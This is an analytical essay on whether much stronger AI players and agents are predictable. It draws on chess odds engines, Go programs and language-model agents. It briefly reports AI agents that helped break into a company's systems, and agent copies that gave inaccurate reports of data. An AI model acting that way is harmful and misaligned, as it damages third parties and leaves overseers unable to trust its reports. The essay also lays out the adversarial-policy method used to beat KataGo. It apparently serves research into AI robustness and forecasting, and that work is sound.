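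Suppose that an expert could predict each of an engine's moves with 90% accuracy. This figure is an assumption, and a generous one compared with the puzzle scores. If the forecasts are independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%.

| Accuracy per move | Average misses in 40 moves | Chance of foreseeing all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
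| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 98% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |

For an even chance of foreseeing the whole game, the expert would need an accuracy of 98.3% per move.

Some games are easier to predict than others, which makes a perfect forecast more likely than the table suggests. If the expert's accuracy is 98% in half of all games and 82% in the other half, it still averages 90%, but the chance of foreseeing all 40 moves in a randomly chosen game rises to 22%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the easier games, so an expert might predict some quiet games from start to finish but have almost no chance of doing so in a complicated one.

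How much a wrong prediction matters depends on which move it gets wrong. Someone who expects the Berlin defence and sees the a-pawn advance loses nothing by being wrong. But a player trying to imitate AlphaZero in the bishop puzzle might move the bishop directly to e3 and then correctly guess that AlphaZero would sacrifice the queen. The sacrifice would then be a blunder, because it loses in the position reached by the wrong bishop move.

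### Whether richer domains favour the stronger mind

Sanders's argument also assumes that chess is a good guide to the rest of the world. Yudkowsky objected in a comment on Sanders's post that a weaker mind is at a greater disadvantage the more complicated and poorly understood the domain is. His example of one extreme was tic-tac-toe, in which a superintelligence could not beat a short computer program. His example of the other was a war between 21st-century Russia and the whole 11th-century world, which Russia would easily win with tanks and, if necessary, nuclear weapons. He placed chess between the two, much closer to tic-tac-toe.

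Another commenter replied that the opposite was at least as likely. In a more complicated domain, extra intelligence might stop helping sooner, which would make the weaker mind's disadvantage smaller. The commenter also thought that the Russian example was convincing only because Russia would bring its whole economy and infrastructure. It is much less obvious that 200 people who arrived in the 11th century with only modern knowledge would conquer the world.

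The reply is right that Yudkowsky's example combines knowledge with resources. But sending 200 people instead of a whole country doesn't isolate the value of knowledge either, because it removes the workforce along with the tanks. Much of Russia's infrastructure exists because people knew how to build it, and the 200 might rebuild some of it if they survived long enough. Neither version provides much evidence about intelligence, since, as Yudkowsky pointed out, the people on both sides belong to the same species.

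Whether chess is close to tic-tac-toe depends on what one compares. A competent adult can draw every game of tic-tac-toe against a perfect player. For chess, *depth of satisficing* (2015) gives the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, a rating of 2850 and estimates that even the best possible play would rate below 3500. On the standard rating scale, a player who is d points weaker should expect to score

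1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. For a difference of 650 points, this comes to about 2 points in 100 games. The ceiling is a rough estimate from a statistical model, and Sanders puts AlphaZero itself at about 3500, so the true ceiling may be higher. By results, then, chess is a long way from tic-tac-toe. It is much closer in how familiar the winning player's ideas are.

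Sanders and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different things. Sanders's evidence mainly concerns how recognisable a stronger player's methods are, while Yudkowsky's claim concerns how badly the weaker side loses. Grandmasters understand most of what AlphaZero does and would still lose to it almost every time, so one can't infer how badly a player will lose from how recognisable the opponent's methods are. People who recognise a superintelligence's methods might likewise be unable to compete with it.

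The games give Yudkowsky's claim some support, because the stronger player's advantage grows from nothing in tic-tac-toe to nearly total in chess, which is far more complicated. But this does not refute the reply, because the advantage could grow up to a point and then shrink in domains where luck, missing information or slow experiments limit every player. Chess has none of these obstacles, since both sides see the whole board and AlphaZero could practise without risk as often as its hardware allowed. Yudkowsky and the commenter could both be right, about different domains.

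Chess also can't show how often surprising methods exist elsewhere. A commenter on Sanders's post argued that if AlphaZero found no secret shortcuts, that was presumably because chess has none, whereas the physical world may have many. Sanders could answer that people already understand paperclip production well, as they do chess. His forecast for any other field depends on how thoroughly people have explored it. Another commenter pointed out that the newest Go programs play openings that experts had considered bad.

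## Chess with missing pieces: whether scarce resources hold back a stronger player

Critics of Vingean unpredictability also argue that a large enough shortage of resources cancels a smarter agent's advantage. Chess players can measure this with games at odds, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces and the rules are otherwise normal. The human rating at which such a game is even shows how much skill the missing pieces are worth.

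In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, Sanders estimated how much losing its queen would weaken AlphaZero. He put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and used grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should then play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it. This 2,000-point drop treats the queen as worth ten pawns, while the traditional value of nine would leave AlphaZero at 1700. On the standard rating scale, a player 1,000 points stronger scores 99.7%, so the grandmaster would give up about one point in 300 games.

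### An amateur against Stockfish

An experiment that the blogger titotal described in *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023) seemed to support Sanders. Titotal, who would be rated about 1100 by FIDE, the international chess federation, played Stockfish 14 at several handicaps. The engine ran at Lichess's highest level, with one second per move. Based on their ratings, titotal would have had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game.

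| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost only 1 game of 10 |
| Both bishops | Won about half of a few games |
| Rook | Drew after about 20 losses, and won after about 30 more games |
| Knight | Lost every one of a few games |

The plan was to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would raise the lead to 50%, at 27 points against 18, and leave Stockfish fewer pieces with which to set traps. Rook odds were much harder than one would expect from the material count. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, so Stockfish could play the opening with almost equal force and win back material before the extra rook mattered.

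From these games, titotal argued that a large enough resource imbalance will defeat any intelligence, and that people might therefore beat a much smarter AI system if they discovered it early. titotal also admitted that chess can't show how large that imbalance would have to be.

Sanders's calculation leaves out the weaker player's skill, which affects how much a missing piece is worth. According to Kaufman, whom the same post quotes, a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, who lose pieces so often that one knight hardly matters.

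Commenters questioned whether Stockfish had shown what a superhuman player can do without a queen, because it had not trained on positions that begin with a piece missing and it chooses moves assuming its opponent will find the best reply. One commenter wondered whether programmers could use the huge collections of online games to build an engine that is superhuman at trapping opponents in handicapped games.

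### Training an engine to play with less

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, built such a player. They began with their ordinary networks and a setting called contempt, which makes the engine choose moves as if its opponent will reply with weaker ones. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. With a bishop gone, the network seemed to "hallucinate" it back onto the board and neglected the pawns it would have protected. The team then trained networks specifically for odds games.

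Two matches at knight odds show the difference between Leela's ordinary network and a specialised one. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara played against the ordinary network, and in December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, played against the specialised one. In the games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 4½ points out of 6 and Liang scored 2 out of 10, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

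The engine's search needed changing too. Suppose that a bot is a rook down and has two possible moves. A solid move gives it a 10% chance of winning. The other move sets a trap, which loses if the opponent finds the right answer but gives a 60% chance of winning if the opponent misses it. If the opponent finds the answer with probability p, the trap wins with probability

0.6 × (1 − p),

which is more than 10% whenever p is less than 5/6. An engine that assumes perfect replies sets p to 1 and always plays the solid move, even against someone who would fall for the trap half the time.

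This explains why the odds engine in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) played worse when it searched further. As an ordinary search examines more positions, it finds the refutations of its own traps and stops setting them. Joshi's alternative examines the opponent's replies normally up to a fixed number of visits. After that, it keeps sampling replies in the same proportions, however bad some prove to be, while still looking for the best moves for its own side. The table shows how often each version won at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

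| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi reports that the new search gained the Leela bots a further 150 rating points against people online. The bots had no more material than before, so the gain came from using it better against those opponents.

### Results in blitz

Most odds games on Lichess are blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. In March 2025, shortly after the bots began using the new search, Kaufman estimated how good a person had to be to break even against them with five minutes plus three seconds per move. Lichess ratings run well above FIDE ratings, so the second column of the table gives rough FIDE equivalents, which Kaufman worked out in April after analysing more games.

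| Leela starts without | Lichess blitz rating needed | Approximate FIDE rating needed |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2550 | 2350 |
| Rook | 3050 | 2750 |
| Knight | 3200 | 2900 |

Magnus Carlsen's Lichess rating was 3131 at the time, so on this estimate even he would lose a blitz match at knight odds. Some of the world's best players did lose heavily. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds. Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did. He drew a match at queen odds, but in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

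Kaufman helps run the bots, choosing their networks and adjusting their settings. Much of the evidence comes from casual games, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an independent analysis of Lichess games, suggests that such records overstate the engine's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and many copy the bot's quick pace and play worse than usual. A commenter added that players may resign early because the games are unrated and they can always get a rematch.

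In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat a bot over 30 consecutive games in which the bot started without its queen and the player started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, with three minutes per player, so Kaufman added a second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the new limit, and only one, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20–14. The bot performed at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale and 2860 on Lichess's at this limit. A second challenge, in which the bot started without both knights, began later that month.

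The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that people make too many careless mistakes in blitz for the results to prove anything, and he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely accept long games for small prizes and that cheating is easier to hide in longer games. But he agreed that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

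### Results in classical games

In classical chess, each player has an hour or more. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that this extra time matters a lot in odds games because it helps the weaker player, who starts with a winning position and mainly needs to avoid mistakes.

The bot played the first classical match at knight odds in January 2025 against Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473 who had advised the Deep Blue team. Benjamin had 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while the bot answered in one or two seconds. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes the result as two wins for Benjamin, one for the bot and five draws, which corresponds to a FIDE performance of about 2430 for the bot. Benjamin won the first two games, and after the first day the team let the bot search 30,000 positions per move instead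 of 20,000. The bot scored better in the five games after that, but five games are too few to show that the change was responsible.

A larger test followed in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, when 19 players faced the bots at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with prizes for wins and draws. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the rook-odds bot won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average FIDE rating of 2166, which gave it a performance rating of 2321. In the 17 games against titled players, its performance rating was 2417. Many of the players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength, so the bot's true performance may have been higher. It played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer.

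From this event, Kaufman estimated that in a classical game, the bot would be evenly matched with a player with a FIDE rating of about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. The rook estimate is based on 31 games. The knight estimate has less support, because the only direct evidence is the match with Benjamin and two games in Jerusalem, both of which the bot won.

### How the bots win

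Handicapped bots avoid exchanging pieces, the opposite of what titotal did. One forum member described the rook-odds bot as choosing the "trickiest" move over the strongest, and thought this would work less well against other engines. Kaufman partly disagreed, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent. Avoiding even exchanges is therefore good play for the side with less material. Choosing traps according to how likely a person is to miss them is a separate skill that depends on a model of human mistakes.

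In Jerusalem, the bot kept positions so complicated that players eventually overlooked something or ran short of time. It rarely won through one obvious blunder. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that nobody with an accuracy below 97% beat a bot, and that some people lost with 90% to 92%. These figures use Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the bot often closed the position so that its opponent could make progress only by giving back material. People needed more than 70 moves on average to defeat it.

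The extra piece therefore gave human players a winning position, but they still had to find dozens of good moves to win. Most could not find them against an opponent that chose positions to make this difficult.

### Whether the shortage made the play more predictable

The bots' methods became easier to predict. Anyone who knows that Leela is a rook down can expect it to avoid exchanges and complicate the game, because a player with less material has few other ways to win. Observers have also learned that the bot often accepts a draw by repeating moves when it is still far behind. This habit is less obvious, and it arises because the bot is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50%.

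In July 2025, an amateur rated 2082 on Lichess made use of this against the rook-odds bot by blocking the position with pawns and then mostly moving his king back and forth between two squares. The forum thread on Nakamura's matches includes three of his blitz games against the bot, all drawn, the longest after 125 moves. He could not have predicted most of the bot's moves, but knowing its method was enough to draw against a far stronger player.

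Exact moves probably became harder to predict, at least for someone using ordinary chess judgement. An expert who predicts the objectively best move will be wrong whenever the bot plays a trap instead. In the example above, the choice between the solid move and the trap depends on whether p is above or below 5/6, so a predictor has to estimate how often strong human players miss the answer as well as how good each move is. Nobody seems to have measured how often experts correctly guess these bots' moves, so this is an inference from how the search works.

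Taking a knight away from the engine clearly made the outcome harder to predict. A grandmaster will predictably lose to a top engine on equal terms, but removing the knight brings the two sides close enough that small differences in form or thinking time decide the match. Before Benjamin's match, Kaufman (2024) called the result "hard to predict" in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, despite his long experience of odds chess. The outcome becomes predictable again only when the shortage is large enough to put the contest well beyond the break-even point.

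### The missing queen reconsidered

Sanders's method extends to the other pieces using the traditional values of three pawns for a knight, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The table compares the resulting ratings with Kaufman's later estimates, all on or near the FIDE scale. The comparison is rough because AlphaZero's 3500 is not a FIDE rating.

| Missing piece | 3500 minus 200 per pawn | Estimate from blitz | Estimate from classical play |
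|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2900 | 2900 | 2600 |
| Rook | 2500 | 2750 | 2400 |
| Queen | 1700 (Sanders: 1500) | 2350 | None |

For blitz, the calculation is right about the knight but 650 points too low for the queen, or 850 points with Sanders's own figure. A grandmaster rated 2500 should score about 70% against a bot that plays at 2350, far less than 99.7%. The calculation went wrong because it subtracted the same 200 points for every pawn's worth of material, and no single number of points per pawn fits all the results. In 2024, the Leela team's rule of thumb for comparing handicaps was about 70 points per pawn, but subtracting nine times that from 3500 would give 2870, which is far too high.

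The calculation overestimated the engine in classical games at knight and rook odds. Neither Benjamin's match nor the Jerusalem event included queen odds, but we can guess from Kaufman's figures. He found that the rook-odds bot performed about 600 points lower in classical games than in blitz. If the drop is the same at queen odds, the bot would play at about 1750, and a grandmaster would score nearly 99%. Sanders may therefore have been right that a grandmaster with plenty of time would crush a superhuman engine that starts without its queen.

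He may also have been right about AlphaZero itself, which never trained for odds games and might have played them as badly as Stockfish did. But his conclusion was about the limits of superintelligence in general, so the relevant engine is the best one anyone could build. A missing queen does limit such an engine. In blitz, though, the limit turned out to be hundreds of rating points higher than he calculated, even though chess has fixed rules and anyone can count the pieces.

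## Go programs: new strategies and a hidden weakness

Sanders found superhuman chess mostly familiar. Go programs surprised experts far more. They first played strong moves that professionals had rejected, and later made a blunder that a novice can learn to avoid.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones do not move, but a connected group comes off the board when the opponent occupies the last empty point next to it. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far more than chess.

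### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Like the later AlphaZero, AlphaGo combined neural networks with search. According to Google DeepMind, it first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself.

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so it could also estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. Google Arts & Culture quotes the professional player Fan Hui as saying that AlphaGo's estimate for its 37th move in the second game was one in ten thousand. He said that the move went "against all conventional teaching". Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him that it was creative.

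With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were still empty, so a blind guess had about one chance in 325 of picking move 37. A forecast based on human play gave the move about one-thirtieth of that probability. If an expert had expected some departure from human play and set aside a tenth of the probability to spread evenly over the empty points, the move would still have received only about one chance in 2,500.

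Move 37 is famous for being unusual, so it can't show how often AlphaGo departed from what experts expected. The programs' openings are better evidence because they recur in game after game.

### An opening that experts had rejected

The best-known example is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone on the third line from both edges of a corner, next to an opponent's stone on the fourth line from both edges. Experts used to consider this a mistake early in the game because the invader gains a small corner while the opponent gains influence over the rest of the board. A commenter on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* pointed out that strong programs play it, and that people have since adopted the programs' opening sequences. Chess programs mostly confirmed the openings people already played, so Go's larger space of strategies seems to have left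 more for machines to discover.

Experts in 2015 knew about the 3-3 invasion and could have explained its purpose, but they misjudged its value. In the 11th century, by contrast, nobody could have put the air conditioner on a list of options. Every option on a Go board is visible, yet a forecaster who listed only the openings that seemed good would probably have left out the 3-3 invasion.

### How professional play changed

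Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the change in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They examined the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, as the judge. Each move received the score

100 − (win rate after KataGo's choice − win rate after the human move),

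with both win rates in per cent. A move that lowers the player's chance of winning by three percentage points therefore scores 97.

The scores changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers found the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game. The table compares the quality of these new moves with that of all other moves, in percentage points of win rate. The baseline is the average quality of the other moves before superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

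| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The game's first new move | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Professionals used to lose about 0.6 points when they tried something new, and afterwards they lost only 0.1. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the general gain of 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 points against an opponent who had not improved.

Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the improvement. By move 21, 99% of games had left all known sequences, yet the quality of play also rose between moves 21 and 50. Quality rose even among moves that differed from KataGo's choice. However, KataGo isn't a neutral measure of quality, because professionals now train with it and may favour the moves it rates highly. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement.

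Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) date the start of the change to before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, they used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups and areas depend on one another. In professional games, this dependence was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and increased from 2008, soon after weaker programs that used tree search appeared. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled close to the level of neural-network programs. So AlphaGo was probably not the only cause, but professionals ended up playing more like the programs.

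About 40% of the moves that Shin and colleagues studied matched KataGo's choice. As in chess, this measures prediction only indirectly. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* puts the rate at just over 37% for Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, so they don't show that he matches the program less often than the average professional.

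### Foreseeing KataGo's moves in a match

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, starting each with two extra stones, a lead of about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had said even one win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested a person might need six stones. He won two games to one after months of studying the program.

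In the game Shin Jin-seo lost, KataGo played an approach to the corner that he didn't recognise, and his early lead disappeared. But in the next game, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, KataGo invaded at the 3-3 point, and the players followed a corner sequence that professionals have studied since AlphaGo made it popular. The sequence took 53 moves and about five minutes, and it settled a quarter of the board.

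Shin Jin-seo could probably foresee most of KataGo's 26 or so moves in this sequence. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* explains that a single deviation from such a sequence can badly damage a player's position. This large gap between the good moves and the alternatives makes it possible to forecast exact moves. Shin knew which moves were good partly because programs had shown them to professionals over the previous ten years.

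He also said that KataGo generally "doesn't take desperate risks", even when it is behind. Ordinary chess engines had the same weakness in odds games until developers built versions that set traps for human opponents. A Go program built for handicap games might likewise be harder to beat with a two-stone handicap. Shin Jin-seo said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently at this handicap.

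### How a machine found KataGo's weakness

Four years earlier, researchers had found a way to beat KataGo without any handicap. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, to win against KataGo in particular. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position they liked, but had no direct access to its internal weights. The training worked as follows:

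1. The attacker began with a random network and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games.
2. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo.
4. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one that searched more.

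The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the attacker. The researchers blocked this trick and trained the attacker again. It then learned what became known as the cyclic attack, in which it lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's own. KataGo failed to protect the ring, and the attacker captured it.

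The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacking program loses to amateurs, so it was beating KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

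Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and a co-author of the paper, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which, according to Wang and colleagues, a human professional would beat virtually any opponent. Before the attack, "nobody can give KataGo nine stones and win" would have seemed a very safe bound, but Pelrine disproved it using only legal moves.

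### Why KataGo misjudges the rings

For most of a game that KataGo loses this way, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when the ring can no longer be saved. Search usually doesn't reveal the danger any earlier.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the type of network was the cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board through small overlapping windows. Wu thought it might have learned a local method for deciding whether a group was safe, which failed on larger groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but a version of the cyclic attack still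 beat it in 78% of games. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

The windows are therefore probably not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. When a program plays only against itself, its opponent has the same weakness, so it may never learn that its way of judging groups fails on rings. This would explain why the attack also works on several other Go programs that learned in a similar way, but nobody has confirmed the explanation.

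### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, Wu began having KataGo start 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised on more of these positions. They also tried their own defence, training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The table gives the results of new attacks on the defended programs. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

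| Defended program | Type of attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
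| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker easily beat the nine-round program when that program searched little, but hardly ever when it searched more. But every defended program lost often to some new attacker, usually one that needed far less computing power than the defender. The new rings differed from the old ones in size and in the stones inside them. These differences are subtle to people and make defending no harder for them, but training the programs on one kind of ring did not reliably prepare them for the next.

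*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines transformer and convolutional layers and reduced the original cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves tests against other attacks to future research. New attackers defeated the earlier defences, so the protection may be weaker than this figure suggests.

### Predicting a program with a known flaw

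Someone who knows about the cyclic attack and sees a ring forming can predict, as KataGo cannot, that KataGo will probably ignore the danger and lose. This doesn't conflict with the copying argument, because the observer has predicted a mistake, and anyone who copied it would lose too. To benefit from the prediction, the observer has to play against KataGo.

The attacker needed only a rough forecast of KataGo's moves to win. In most of the experiments, it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, although KataGo did. Its forecasts were much less useful against programs it had not trained on. It won only 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who understood the idea behind the attack beat both, which suggests that knowledge of the general method carried over better than the attacker's learned play.

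The flaw was much harder to find than to use. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied its analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it. The researchers reasoned that KataGo must have some weakness, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, but they couldn't tell from this where the weakness was or how serious it would be. They had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They discovered the rings only through a machine search with unlimited practice games and access to KataGo's network.

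This limits the objection from uneven capabilities. An observer who knows a program's weaknesses can make good forecasts, but cannot work out those weaknesses from its general strength. After several failed defences, an observer could reasonably expect the next version of KataGo to lose to some form of cyclic attack. But the observer would have had no reason from those failures to expect the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Knowing about the cyclic weakness also helps little in predicting KataGo's ordinary games. To prepare for those, Shin Jin-seo still had to spend months studying how it plays.

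## Language-model agents: what uneven skills reveal about their methods

Researchers found KataGo's flaw only by training another program to look for it. The weaknesses of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easier to find because people use them for almost every kind of mental task. The objection from uneven capabilities is therefore more likely to hold for language models, because observers who already know what a system does badly may be able to predict which methods it will avoid.

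Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, described AI expertise as "very high in very narrow areas, but non-existent elsewhere". Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but couldn't move a piece on a physical board. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* but couldn't play chess. Bundy, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, rejected the idea that machines are climbing a single scale of intelligence, past animals and then people. He expected the weak areas to shrink but never disappear. He also expected people to organise machines into coalitions and step in whenever a system met a problem it couldn't handle.

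Bundy argued that incompetent machines are a more urgent danger than very intelligent ones. He called AI systems "inherently hard to verify" because their behaviour is open-ended, and he did not claim that uneven machines are predictable. He also complained that people who see a machine win at Go assume it must be clever in other ways. An observer needs an accurate profile of a system's skills before its unevenness can help predict its behaviour.

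### The profile of a language model

Language models aren't narrow in Bundy's sense, since a single model can write essays, solve equations and program computers. But their skills are uneven. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability was worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 would match the adult.

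| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling a conversation from the day before. The scores are rough. People assign them by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights for the ten abilities would also be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because a high score in one ability can hide the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend reporting the whole profile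 of scores.

Newer models are uneven too. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to analyse more than a thousand very long records of what some OpenAI agents had done. (An agent here is a language model that can run programs and use other tools over many steps.) METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the events. Other copies of this model had helped to break into a company's computer systems. The copies METR used made it possible to finish in days, but one overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

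### What follows from one weak step

Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. An agent succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the steps but only 10% of the time at the other. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.99⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 0.091, or about 9%.

Perfecting the nine good steps would raise this only to 10%. Improving the weak one makes a much larger difference.

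| Chance of success at the weak step | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% |

A plan can never succeed more often than its least reliable step, even if the steps aren't independent. An observer who knows that an agent is very weak at one step can therefore predict that it will rarely succeed by that plan. The observer may also be able to predict the agent's method by elimination. If another plan has only three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it works 51% of the time, and a sensible agent should choose it.

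The second forecast assumes the agent can recognize its own weakness. KataGo couldn't, and it kept building rings it couldn't defend. For a similar reason, Bundy wanted designers to give AI systems an internal model of their own limits. An agent without such a model may attempt the ten-step plan anyway, and the observer would then have predicted the outcome correctly but not the method.

The 9% also applies to a single attempt. If the agent can tell whether the weak step has worked, and can repeat it without penalty, seven independent attempts give it a 52% chance of at least one success. With 22 attempts the chance is 90%, and the whole plan succeeds 82% of the time. Several agents can also share the work. If each of 700 agents has one chance in a thousand of making a discovery, there is a 50% chance that at least one will, and it can then tell the others. So an observer needs to know how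 many attempts the agent can make and whether it has help, as well as how skilled it is.

### Ways around a weakness

An agent can also replace the step it is weak at. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories may instead reread a very long text that contains everything it needs. A model that recalls facts unreliably may look them up with a search tool. An observer who ruled out a method because of the weakness would be wrong, even though the weakness remains.

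Hendrycks and colleagues think that such substitutes are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst part. The comparison holds for a model working alone with a fixed set of parts, but it is less useful once the model can make up for a weak part by using a database, a person or another agent.

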